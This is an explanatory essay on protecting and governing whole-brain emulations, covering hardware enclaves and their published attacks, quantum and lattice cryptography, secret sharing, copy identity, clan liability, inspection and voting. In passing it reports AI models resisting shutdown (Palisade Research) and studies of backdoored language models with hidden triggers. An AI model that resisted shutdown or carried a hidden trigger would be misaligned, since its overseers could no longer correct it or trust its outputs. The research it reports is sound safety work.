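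Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum had used the same kind of device in 2008 to build one-time programs, which can run only once. The programmer scrambles the program so that each bit of the input has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The devices release one key per bit, and those keys unlock the answer for that input alone. A one-time program could sign a single contract or test a single password, but it would be a poor way to run a mind. A common scrambling method takes about 32 bytes for each "and" operation, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of the brain's firing neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even if each of those operations took only one "and", the scrambled program for one second of emulation would take up 32 million terabytes.

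### How well trusted chips hold up

Cloud companies already sell a form of hardware protection. Recent processors from Intel and AMD can keep a customer's program and data encrypted in memory, so that the owner of the machine can't read them. The processor also signs a statement, called an attestation, confirming that it is genuine and identifying the program it is running. Programs protected this way run at nearly full speed, so this method is much more practical for an emulation than obfuscation is.

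However, it was designed mainly against dishonest software, and an emulation's operator can also open the computer's case. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called Battering RAM, which uses a circuit board costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory. The board can save encrypted data and send it back later, and the processor accepts the old data as current. This effectively returns part of a protected program to an earlier state without decrypting anything.

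TEE.fail, an attack published the same month, uses less than $1,000 of equipment to monitor the data passing between processor and memory in newer machines. The researchers extracted secret keys, including some used for attestation. An operator with one of those keys could persuade an emulation that it was moving into a protected machine, then run it on an ordinary one and read everything. Intel and AMD responded that their designs don't cover attacks by someone with physical access.

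Some attacks can be carried out with software alone. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, an attack that lets malicious software interfere with a protected program running on the same AMD server. AMD issued fixes, but an operator who wanted to attack an emulation could choose not to install them.

Christiano's counter chip would be easier to defend than a whole processor because it does so little. Manufacturers could wrap it in sensors that erase the key if anyone cuts into the chip, as they already do with banks' security modules.

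A physically unclonable function would make the chip's key harder to steal while the chip was switched off. No two chips are exactly alike. When some kinds of memory are switched on, their cells settle at 0 or 1 in a pattern particular to that chip, and the chip can compute a key from the pattern instead of storing one. If the key to a saved state existed only in one chip, a thief who copied the state would also need that chip to decrypt it. Despite the name, researchers in Berlin made a working clone of such a function in 2013 by altering a second chip with a beam of ions. Even an unclonable key would not prevent rewinding, because the right chip can decrypt an old state as well as a new one.

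### What quantum physics can protect

Quantum physics does forbid some copying. A quantum bit can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a combination of the two called a superposition. Suppose a machine could copy both basic states, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine would treat each part of a superposition separately:

|0⟩ + |1⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩

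Two real copies would instead be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩) = |0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩

These are different states, so no machine can copy every quantum state. This is the no-cloning theorem.

The no-cloning theorem doesn't protect ordinary data, and an emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom define it is ordinary data. The theorem would help only if the mind, or a key needed to run it, were stored in a quantum state. Christiano suggests storing the key that way. The operator would have a small quantum computer holding a secret in superposition. Before each step, the controller would tell it to change the secret irreversibly and require proof that it had done so. Someone who wanted to run the emulation on two different inputs would need the old secret twice, but it would be gone after the first use. Christiano gave at least 85% odds that the idea could work, though he said it still needed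 new ideas and analysis.

The protection would start only after the emulation had set up the secret, so a thief with an earlier copy could give each duplicate a new secret. It would also fail against a quantum computer large enough to run the home in superposition.

A related tool is the one-shot signature, which uses a quantum key that can sign only one message, even if whoever made the key was dishonest. Using a controller that accepted only inputs signed this way would not require trusting a chip manufacturer. But the known constructions use obfuscation, so they would still have its computational overhead.

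Quantum encryption might also help a blackmail victim like Ana, who can't tell whether a thief has deleted a copy of her. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion* (2026) is part of a line of research on encrypting data in quantum states. The holder can measure those states to destroy the message and produce a certificate that others can check. Ana could trust the certificate only if the thief had never had her in any other form, because a thief who had already decrypted her would have ordinary data to copy.

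### What the operator could still do

None of these schemes can force an operator to run an emulation. Readers of *Secure homes for digital people* objected that the operator could delete the emulation or leave it paused forever. One reply was that an operator who can't exploit an emulation has little reason to steal it. A reader also pointed out that protection against rewinding interferes with backups, because starting from a backup is a form of rewinding. To recover, the emulation would have to receive every signed input since the backup again, in order, and a hostile operator would be unlikely to hand over the record. Trusted outsiders could certify that the main instance was lost and allow the backup to start without those inputs, but the emulation would lose whatever it had experienced since the backup.

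Another reader thought that retreating into a sealed home while a captor cut off all contact would amount to solitary confinement. The emulation could pause itself or create a companion. It could also invite friends to live inside its home, but any who wanted their own sealed homes within it would be slowed down twice. If each layer slowed them by a factor of 10, they would run a hundred times slower than normal.

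Without accessing the sealed mind, an attacker might also train an AI to imitate the emulation using everything it has said to the outside world, then practice attacks on the imitation.

One proposal from the same discussion would use a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The emulation would regularly post a fingerprint of its state and refuse to continue until others had added to the record. If it saw too many posts from its own copies, it would stop. An operator could show it a fake record, but extending the fake convincingly would take a great deal of computing. Like the counter chip, this would limit how many different lives the emulation led, but not how many identical ones.

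### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

All of this assumes that the underlying mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and in late 2026 AI systems weakened some of those beliefs. The most important one here concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two equations such as 3a + 5b = 31 and 2a + 7b = 39 are easy to solve (a is 2 and b is 5). But if there are hundreds of unknowns and each equation contains a small random error, there is no known efficient method. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors (LWE), and much of modern homomorphic encryption depends on its difficulty. To save space and time, most practical systems use structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which the numbers in the equations follow a pattern.

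On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by one of its AI models, that exploits this pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed. If the algorithm took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the number of steps from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, whereas an algorithm that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. Making the blocks larger can therefore add much less security than users thought.

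The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Unstructured lattices appear to be unaffected, but they need larger keys. In a later update, which Tsai quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson added that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the number of blocks, so the practical effect may depend on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

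Systems in use today are safe from the current attack. CIRG calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of the main American standards. NIST (2026), which sets those standards, said it remained confident in them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use blocks of 256 to 1,024, while the attack has an advantage only at extremely large sizes.

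Homomorphic encryption is probably more exposed than the standards, because it commonly uses a single block with a size in the thousands or tens of thousands. CIRG's estimate covers only the standards, so it doesn't show how large the difference is. Switching to unstructured lattices would be safer but would make an already slow method slower.

The consequences for obfuscation depend on the construction. The 2020 construction partly relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break anyway. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion* lists several candidates meant to resist quantum computers, including one based on NTRU, a structured lattice problem. Ryan says cryptographers should reassess the strength of an NTRU-based signature standard, among others, and the obfuscation candidate presumably needs the same scrutiny. Many security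 proofs for obfuscation also assume that an attack takes at least 2^(nᶜ) steps, for some fixed c above zero. For large enough n, n^(log n) is smaller than that, however small c is, so any proof that makes this assumption about the affected problems no longer holds against quantum attackers.

A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Encryption doesn't rest directly on the hypothesis, but the algorithm that refuted it can help attack encryption. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the cryptographer Nigel Smart's direction, applies the algorithm to Ring-LWE on ordinary computers. The attack divides the exponent of the running time by roughly the square root of a logarithm, or about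 4.5 for a problem with a million parts. According to the paper, the attack's fixed overhead is too large for it to overtake existing methods at any practical size. An improvement this small also wouldn't break the usual assumption in obfuscation proofs.

Other discoveries may matter sooner. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027.

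If someone steals an encrypted mind in 2060 and the encryption fails in 2090, the thief can start the mind then. A bank is less exposed because it can replace its encryption before an attack becomes practical, and most messages that a thief recorded earlier will be out of date by then.

### Dividing a mind among several hosts

Secret sharing doesn't have this weakness, because a single share contains no information about the secret, so even a better computer couldn't extract any. An owner could divide a whole saved state this way and store the shares with different companies.

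Several hosts can also compute on shares without putting them together. Suppose each of three hosts holds one point on the line 7 + 3x, which hides the number 7, and one on the line 5 + x, which hides 5. The first host's points, at x = 1, are 10 and 6, which it adds to get 16. The second host's points, at x = 2, are 13 and 7, which it adds to get 20. The line through (1, 16) and (2, 20) meets x = 0 at 12, which is 7 + 5, although neither host knew either number. Multiplication requires the hosts to exchange messages, but cryptographers worked out how to do this in the 1980s. Three hosts could therefore run an emulation together, and none of them could read or copy it alone. One host couldn't rewind it either, since its old shares would no longer match the others' new ones.

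This would take far less computation than obfuscation, but the messages would slow the emulation down. If a millisecond of brain activity took twenty rounds of messages, and each round took a millisecond, the emulation would run at a twentieth of human speed. It would also have to choose hosts that were unlikely to conspire, because any two of the three could rebuild the whole mind. A thief who broke into two of them could do the same.

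## How could anyone trust a mind that has copies?

Choosing hosts that won't conspire requires knowing whom to trust, and people usually start by recognising each other. A bank manager who has dealt with Ana for years recognises her by her face, her voice and her memory of their last meeting, but every instance of Ana has these. The caller might be the Ana who opened the account, a spur she made this morning, or a copy that a thief has edited. Even if the caller is honest, the manager needs to know whether the other Anas will honour what she signs.

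### Keys, records and edits

A security chip, kept apart from the saved state, can help show which instance is calling. When Ana makes a second instance, she gives it its own chip. Her chip signs a certificate that lists the public key for checking the new instance's signatures, the time of copying and what the instance may do, such as spend up to 500 from her account.

The chip can't distinguish the original Ana from a copy. A thief who controls the server could connect a copy to the chip in place of the original, so a signature is only as reliable as the controls on access to the chip.

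Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copy history. Ana's certificates would form a family tree, and the bank could follow the signatures from the caller back to the Ana who opened the account. A stolen copy would not be in the tree, so a thief couldn't use it for banking if the bank required a certificate from every caller.

Detecting an edit is harder. Comparing the saved state with an older one doesn't help much, because an hour of ordinary life also changes the state. If the emulation adds no random noise, an auditor could start from an archived state, feed in the recorded inputs and check whether the result matches the present state. This takes as much computing as running the emulation through that period the first time. Checking a random 1% of the five-minute intervals between archived states would take far less computing, but would catch a single edit only 1%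 of the time.

### Making the whole clan pay

Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins, and he expects clans to share legal liability. An individual instance can be a poor target for punishment. A spur, or short-lived copy, that signs a fraudulent contract at noon may no longer exist by evening, and another instance may have the money. If a clan of 1,000 has to repay a fraud of 1 million, each member loses 1,000 and has a reason to watch the others. Bostrom and Shulman compare shared liability to holding a person responsible for what they did last year. They suggest that related instances may be closer to each other than a person is to their distant past self.

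Whether shared liability works depends on what the copies care about. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both. They also mention a real case from Brazil, where a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins had fathered a child and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

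Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company for AI agents, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. Only acts that carry its digital certificate bind the company, and they do so even if the AI that used the certificate was disobeying orders. The AIs in charge therefore have a strong reason to share the certificate only with AIs they trust.

A clan could adopt the same rule for its contracts, since others can refuse any contract that lacks a certificate. But crimes such as burglary don't require a signature, so a clan could blame them on a stolen copy. If courts accept that excuse, dishonest clans will commit crimes through unregistered copies, but if courts reject it, honest clans will be held responsible for what thieves force their stolen members to do.

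### Sharing a secret in a safe

Copying also allows some kinds of trust that people have never had. Suppose a chemist called Ravi has a recipe for a battery that lasts twice as long as existing ones. Mei would pay 5 million for the recipe if she believed him, but if he shows it to her as proof, she can use it without paying.

If both are emulations, each can make a spur. They put the spurs in a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a safe, with a library of chemistry. Ravi's spur explains the recipe and Mei's spur looks for faults. After eight subjective hours, or 29 seconds at a thousand times human speed, Mei's spur decides whether the recipe is worth 5 million. The computer outputs yes or no and erases everything else. Mei can rely on the answer because it comes from someone with her knowledge and suspicions, but she doesn't learn the recipe.

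Hanson's *Bits Of Secrets* sets out the idea with the example of someone who wants a friend to skip a party without revealing that the friend's ex will be there. It also lists ways secrets can leak. If the safe could stop at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, Mei's spur could encode 10 bits of the recipe in its choice of moment (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the safe should always run for a standard time. Outsiders also shouldn't be able to see which library pages the spurs opened. Using many safes is risky too, because twenty answers to well-chosen questions could pick out one recipe from about a million.

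Mei could also misuse the one bit she gets by deciding beforehand that her spur will answer yes if the recipe contains cobalt, whether or not the recipe works. Ravi could discourage this by making a yes binding, so that the trick might cost her 5 million.

Inside the safe, Ravi's spur might reveal that Ravi has arranged to hurt Mei unless she says yes. Hanson suggests adding an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can make the safe return "void". But a judge might not notice subtler manipulation. For example, if Ravi had stolen a copy of Mei, he could have rehearsed on it until he found an argument that would fool her. Ravi and Mei also have to trust whoever runs the computer not to keep a copy of the spurs.

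Cryptography can already prove some claims without revealing the evidence. *Anonymous credentials*, a primer on a cryptography blog, describes credentials that let people prove a fact about themselves, such as being old enough to enter a site, without revealing anything else. But these proofs require a precise statement that a computer can check. A safe could also handle questions of judgement, such as whether a compromise would survive a committee vote.

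### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman apply a similar idea to searches of private computers. A digital mind with full access would look for crimes, report whether it had found any, and discard its memories of the search, so owners could keep their lawful secrets even from the police. Hanson imagines police using spurs in the same way.

Weapons inspectors have built a crude version of this. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead, but the warhead's owner wants to hide the design. Britain and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007 and developed a detector that measures radiation from the container but shows only a green or red light. Each side still has to be sure that the other hasn't tampered with the detector.

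Such a brief report is hard to check. If 100 of 10,000 computers hold a stolen mind, and the inspector catches 95% of the thieves but wrongly accuses 1% of the innocent owners, it will accuse 95 guilty people and 99 innocent ones. A second inspection by a different mind would help, but a copy of the same inspector would probably repeat the mistakes.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest making the inspector's source code public so that everyone can verify how it works. This would be less informative if the inspector were an emulation, because nobody knows how to read loyalties from a brain model. Publishing the code would also help criminals, who could run the inspector on their own machines and try disguises until one fooled it. Publishing a hundred different inspectors and choosing one at random for each inspection would make that harder. But no inspector can examine data it can't decrypt, and Bostrom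 and Shulman expect wider use of cryptography to make some things easier to hide.

### Treaties between rivals

Two hostile states would need an inspector that neither controls. Bostrom and Shulman call an AI that enforces an agreement a "treaty bot", and think many treaties would need one with at least human-level abilities. The states could build it together in a form that both can understand, but the more skilled side might hide a function that the other can't find. If the less skilled side built the bot and the more skilled side inspected it, hidden functions would be less likely, but the bot might not be capable enough. The more skilled side might also find a weakness, say nothing and exploit it later.

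Hidden functions in current AI can be hard to find or remove. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a secret trigger that no practical inspection would find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

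*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests a way for rival countries to carry out inspections without agreeing on one trustworthy mind. Each country contributes its own copies to joint inspection teams, which run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Every member can raise the alarm independently. Messages home are short and public, to prevent members from hiding codes in them. The teams are also regularly reset to earlier saved versions, so a country can admit them without its rival learning military secrets.

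Each state has to trust only its own members of the team, which is easier than understanding the other side's AI. But the country being inspected might fool the whole team with false sensor readings. A copy could also leak a secret through the timing of an innocent-looking message. And a state that wanted a war could tell its own inspectors to report a violation that never happened.

### Superorganisms

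The joint teams work only if a government can trust its own copies, and Shulman argues that it could. Testers would study one saved emulation through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. Regularly replacing workers with fresh copies of that emulation would then preserve the loyalties the testers had confirmed. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

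He expects competition to favour superorganisms. A superorganism could save the state of a rested, focused worker and start every short task from it, which he thinks might multiply output severalfold. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage could price other emulations out of the market. Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers, self-interested people would be put off by their own 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace the members it lost.

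Whether copies would be this loyal depends on the kind of goals they have. Philosophers call a goal indexical if it refers to the person who has it. Arbel and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and wouldn't be satisfied if a friend climbed it instead. If Ana mainly wants to survive and there are two Anas, each wants her own survival, and either might sacrifice the other. Shulman answers that before copying herself, Ana would care equally about both successors, so she would have a reason to train them to care about each other.

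AI models provide a little evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told several models that no other copy of them existed and that they would never run again if the computer shut down. Models that had already resisted shutdown then resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But the warning might just have made the shutdown seem more important.

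In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that keeping copies' values the same would make them less competitive. Copies with different jobs adapt to those jobs, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A group that kept restarting the same saved state would therefore innovate less, and specialists might beat it at each task. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same coordination. For example, an emulation could agree before copying that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He grants that copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate somewhat better than strangers, but doesn't expect this to produce groups the size of a civilisation.

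Hanson's objection is most convincing for ordinary work, where losing specialists would be damaging. A state choosing guards or weapons inspectors might accept that damage, because a single betrayal could be much worse.

The same loyalty could be dangerous for outsiders. Hanson expects nepotism within clans to be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today, and to make people rely less on experts. If one clan supplies both a company's accountants and its auditors, the auditors might excuse a fraud without being asked, because they could guess what the accountants wanted. Investigators might then find no messages between the two groups. Language models have already shown a similar bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models rated their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good.

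Companies could require auditors to come from a different clan, but Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans, few enough for some to trade favours. Punishing individual members might not deter a clan whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest the law may instead have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members.

### A million votes from one voter

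A clan could also use its numbers to win elections. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked readers about this problem in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations. A clan doubles each time all its members copy themselves, so one voter becomes 1,024 after ten doublings and 1,048,576 after twenty. In a country where one party would win by 5.2 million votes to 4.8 million, a single supporter of the losing party could reverse the result with twenty doublings. If hardware costs 10 per copy per hour, running them all for an hour while they vote would cost about 10.5 million.

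Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a thousand copies running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about as much as one running at human speed. Each slow copy would experience about 43 seconds during a twelve-hour polling day, enough time to mark a ballot.

| Voting rule | Clan's votes after twenty doublings |
|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 1,048,576 |
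| Limit of ten instances per original person | 10 |
| One vote per original person | 1, shared by the whole clan |
| Votes weighted by speed | 1,048,576 at human speed, or 1 if all the copies share the hardware of one |

Limits on copying would preserve one vote per instance, but they would be hard to enforce. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* argued that because copying is so useful, limits would lead either to a huge majority of copies without votes or to an illegal underworld. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might get less political power than similar minds, so that nobody would gain by making them.

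If each original person shares one vote with all their copies, nobody gains votes by copying themselves, but copies who have grown apart can be left with almost no say. After twenty doublings, each copy would have less than a millionth of a vote, even if the copies had lived separately for a century and agreed about nothing. If a deleted copy's share went to the survivors, copies could gain voting power by deleting each other. The rule should also ignore unregistered copies. Otherwise, a thief who made 999 copies of Ana could cut her vote to a thousandth.

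Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. A thousand copies running at a thousandth of human speed would then have one vote between them. But 1,001 emulations running at a thousand times human speed would outvote a million humans, so the system would favour whoever could afford fast hardware. It would also need intrusive monitoring, as Hanson acknowledges, because otherwise voters could speed up only for polling day.

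Of these rules, one vote per original person best resists a rich clan, but it is unfair to copies that separated long ago. It also requires officials to know which accounts belong to the same person.

### One person, many accounts

Websites already have this problem, because one person with the right software can open thousands of accounts. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a proof by the computer scientist John Douceur that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority certifies identities. Current proposals differ mainly in who that authority should be.

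World, an identity project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they haven't enrolled before. Each person can then prove to a website that they have enrolled without revealing who they are. The proof includes a code that reveals repeat visits by the same person to that site but doesn't link them to visits to other sites. By World's own count, about 18 million people have enrolled. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that proof of being human still requires an Orb. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that World planned to expand its use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. World has also launched checks for banks and AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*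 (Singal, 2026).

An enrolled person could still give their credential to someone else, so World is also working on ways to check who is using it. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design that compares faces inside a protected cloud processor. The processor has access to the raw images, so users have to trust the hardware.

Porcelli would rely on governments instead of iris scans. European Union countries must offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. In Porcelli's design, the owner uses the wallet to prove to an organisation called an issuer that they have a state identity document. The issuer then signs a fixed number of digital tokens without seeing their contents, like signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper. The owner uses one token to enter a website, which checks the signature and rejects any token it has already seen. The issuer and the website can't tell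 from the tokens who visited, even if they compare records.

If an issuer gives each person 20 tokens a month, one person can appear as at most 20 visitors to a site in that month. If a site accepts tokens from three such issuers, the limit rises to 60. An election would need a limit of one. Current wallets can't enforce any of these limits, because users can delete the pseudonym an issuer knows them by and get another. People can also rent out their tokens. Porcelli notes that in Idena, an earlier scheme that tested whether users were human, people rented their keys to "puppeteers".

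Copying a token wouldn't give a clan extra visits to the same site. If a million Anas had the same token, the site would admit the first to use it and reject the others. But if a thief's copy got in first, the real Ana would be shut out. The token also wouldn't show whether a human, an emulation or a program was using it, because Porcelli deliberately lets people delegate to software.

An emulation might have trouble getting tokens at all. It has no iris for an Orb to scan, and if creating the emulation destroyed the original brain, the state may have cancelled the person's identity document when it recorded the death.

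## What laws and institutions could protect digital minds?

An emulation whose identity document lapsed when its original died might also be unable to own property, and one of the main proposals for protecting emulations relies on ownership. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) calls for strict privacy and says emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or at least have legal protection for it, since it is "in a sense their physical bodies". Someone who shuts down an emulation by switching off their own server has at most broken a contract with a customer. Sandberg's rule would bring this closer to switching off a patient's ventilator to kill them, which is murder.

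Owning the computer she runs on wouldn't help Ana protect a stolen copy of herself running on the thief's machine. A law could give every emulation the computer it runs on, but then Ana could acquire other people's computers by copying herself onto them. Tenancy law may be a better model. A landlord owns the flat but can't walk in at will or evict a tenant without notice. A similar law could require a host to give Ana notice before pausing her, to let her take her saved state elsewhere, and to keep no copy.

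In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg also asked whether emulations have a right to run at human speed. If a host slowed Ana to a thousandth of that speed, she would experience an hour with a human friend as 3.6 seconds. The host would have cut her off from human society without deleting or hurting her.

### Vulnerability on a rented server

Chomanski uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if:

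1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish;
2. B can get it only from A;
3. A is free to withhold it.

Suppose Ana, a digital mind, needs computing time on a rented server. If the operator holds her only saved state, nobody else can run her. If the contract lets the operator suspend her at will, the operator can withhold that computing time at any moment.

Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. Ana becomes less vulnerable if more independent hosts can run her, if she has less need of what they provide, or if the law limits their discretion. But having more hosts makes her deletion less likely and her theft more likely. Suppose she leaves a readable saved state with five hosts, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing it and a separate 1% chance of copying it illegally. The chance that all five lose it in the same year is one in ten billion, but the chance that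 at least one copies it is about 4.9%. Encrypting the saved states would remove most of this extra risk, but not the risk from the host that is running her.

Chomanski compares an emulation to a small child because both depend on others to survive, but the emulation has an adult's abilities and may never become independent. One objection is that adults often make themselves vulnerable, for instance by falling in love or boarding a plane. He answers that lovers seldom depend on each other for survival and that passengers choose to fly, whereas nobody can ask an emulation for consent before it exists. This answer is less convincing for a person who chose to be uploaded and regards the emulation as themselves, but it fully applies to a stolen copy.

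### The genie's offer

Chomanski then asks when it is acceptable to make someone this vulnerable. In his thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a child who would otherwise never live. The genie will also implant a device that can change the child's mood, intelligence or personality, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Balthasar will control the device for the rest of the child's life.

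Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always does what justice requires. If people there are selfish and enjoy cruelty, he should refuse, and appointing inspectors wouldn't help because they would be cruel too. Most real people are somewhere in between. Chomanski concludes that whether scientists may create emulations depends largely on how others can be expected to use their power over the emulations.

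Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit might object even to the first case. In their view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. This objection matters in practice for emulations, since a kind operator can go bankrupt and sell the server to someone else.

### Can competition protect emulations?

A government could license the people who create emulations, inspect their work and punish abuse. Chomanski objects that licensers and inspectors are as selfish and ignorant as anybody else. Companies might capture the licensing body and use it to keep out rivals. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and reviews that found no workable way to measure how well research ethics boards work. He makes the same objection to Sandberg's proposal, because ordinary people would have to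 enforce it. Voters could in principle correct bad regulators, but he doubts many would take the trouble to learn how emulations were being treated.

He proposes that emulations pay competing agencies to protect them. An agency that neglected its customers would lose them to a rival, so even a selfish owner would have a reason to protect them. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, and countries would compete to protect them in return for taxes.

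Chomanski judges public institutions by their record and private ones mostly by their incentives. The public record is also hard to interpret, because child-protection services investigate families already in the most trouble. He presents his proposal as a sketch, and it would have difficulty helping the emulations that most need help.

Poor emulations couldn't pay for protection. If Ana earns 11 an hour and her hardware costs 10, she can't afford an agency that charges 2. A clan might get a lower price by buying protection for a thousand members in one data centre. Otherwise somebody would have to subsidise her, and if the government did, she would again depend on officials.

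Leaving a bad agency is also harder for an emulation than for a human. Ana moves by sending a file, and her old host can keep a copy. A host that can go on secretly using the copy has less reason to worry about losing her as a customer.

A stolen copy can't hire anyone to protect it, because the thief controls its messages. Chomanski suggests that if an emulation is the same person as its original, people could buy protection for their emulated lives before they are scanned. He also expects protection agencies to look for secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring electricity use. But an agency paid by subscription has little reason to search for a copy that nobody knows is missing.

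Another of Chomanski's ideas would suit stolen copies better. He proposes it for emulated animals, which, like stolen copies, can't sign contracts. Outsiders could sue an abuser on a victim's behalf and keep part of the damages. If a search costs 50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a stolen copy, it becomes worthwhile once the searcher's share exceeds 500,000. Chomanski admits that such searchers would profit from abuse. A dishonest searcher might plant a stolen copy on a rich company's server and then claim to have found it there.

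Agencies could also collude. If three agencies agreed not to take each other's customers, Ana would be no better off than under a monopoly, and stopping them would require a competition authority with power over all three. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that private protection agencies in one territory would tend towards a single dominant agency, because customers prefer the agency that can win disputes with the others. If he was right, competition might not last long.

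Competition between countries has a similar problem, since operators can move too. Shipowners often register vessels in countries with rules that are cheap to follow, and the crew has little say in the choice. Chomanski worries that countries might narrow their definition of abuse to attract emulation research, and isn't sure how to prevent it.

### Monitoring private computers

Bostrom and Shulman argue nearly the opposite, that society needs to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold a digital mind, including privately owned computers. Otherwise an owner could imprison or kill someone inside a machine without anybody noticing. They suggest an equivalent of child-protection services, and expect minimum-wage and safety laws to apply inside computers if most work takes place there. They also want rules on creating minds, because a company that makes them for profit may not feel a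 parent's sympathy.

A thought experiment in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) shows why the protection of digital minds should not be left to their owners. A company builds a digital mind called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It tests whether she would harm humanity by tricking her into believing that she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also frequently returns her to a productive state, and finds that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just come back from a holiday. A search for stolen minds would miss Emma, because the company is using only the powers that come with owning the computer she runs on.

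One stage of her training fits about 10 million subjective years into just under two years of clock time, so human inspectors would have the same trouble keeping up with her as human owners would with fast slaves. Software or other digital minds would have to carry out the inspections continuously.

Regulators would also struggle to decide which computers to watch. At Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second, running a brain model at human speed would take about a thousand leading AI chips of the mid-2020s. Together these use about as much electricity as several hundred homes, which an electricity company would notice. But one chip with enough storage could run the model at a thousandth of the speed, using less power than a small heater. Each subjective hour would then take about six weeks. That is too slow for selling labour, but a patient thief might accept it to get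 a valuable password, and cheaper chips will make it faster. Regulators of large data centres could therefore detect mass forced labour much more easily than the torture or questioning of a single copy.

Bostrom and Shulman also consider that a powerful AI might commit "mind crime" by imagining people in such detail that they were conscious, and then abusing them. Preventing this could require inspectors to examine the AI's private thoughts. Similar access to an emulation would let inspectors read its secrets.

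The tools used to inspect computers would themselves attract thieves. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used wiretapping functions built for the police to spy on about a hundred phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Thieves would have even more reason to target an inspectorate with access to every computer.

Suppose a million emulations live on 1,000 equal-sized hosts, and each host has a 1% chance a year of losing all its minds to a thief. On average, thieves take 10,000 minds a year. Suppose monitoring halves this number but creates a small yearly chance that a thief uses the inspectors' access to copy everyone.

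| Yearly chance of a breach through the inspectors | Average thefts from hosts | Average thefts through the inspectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
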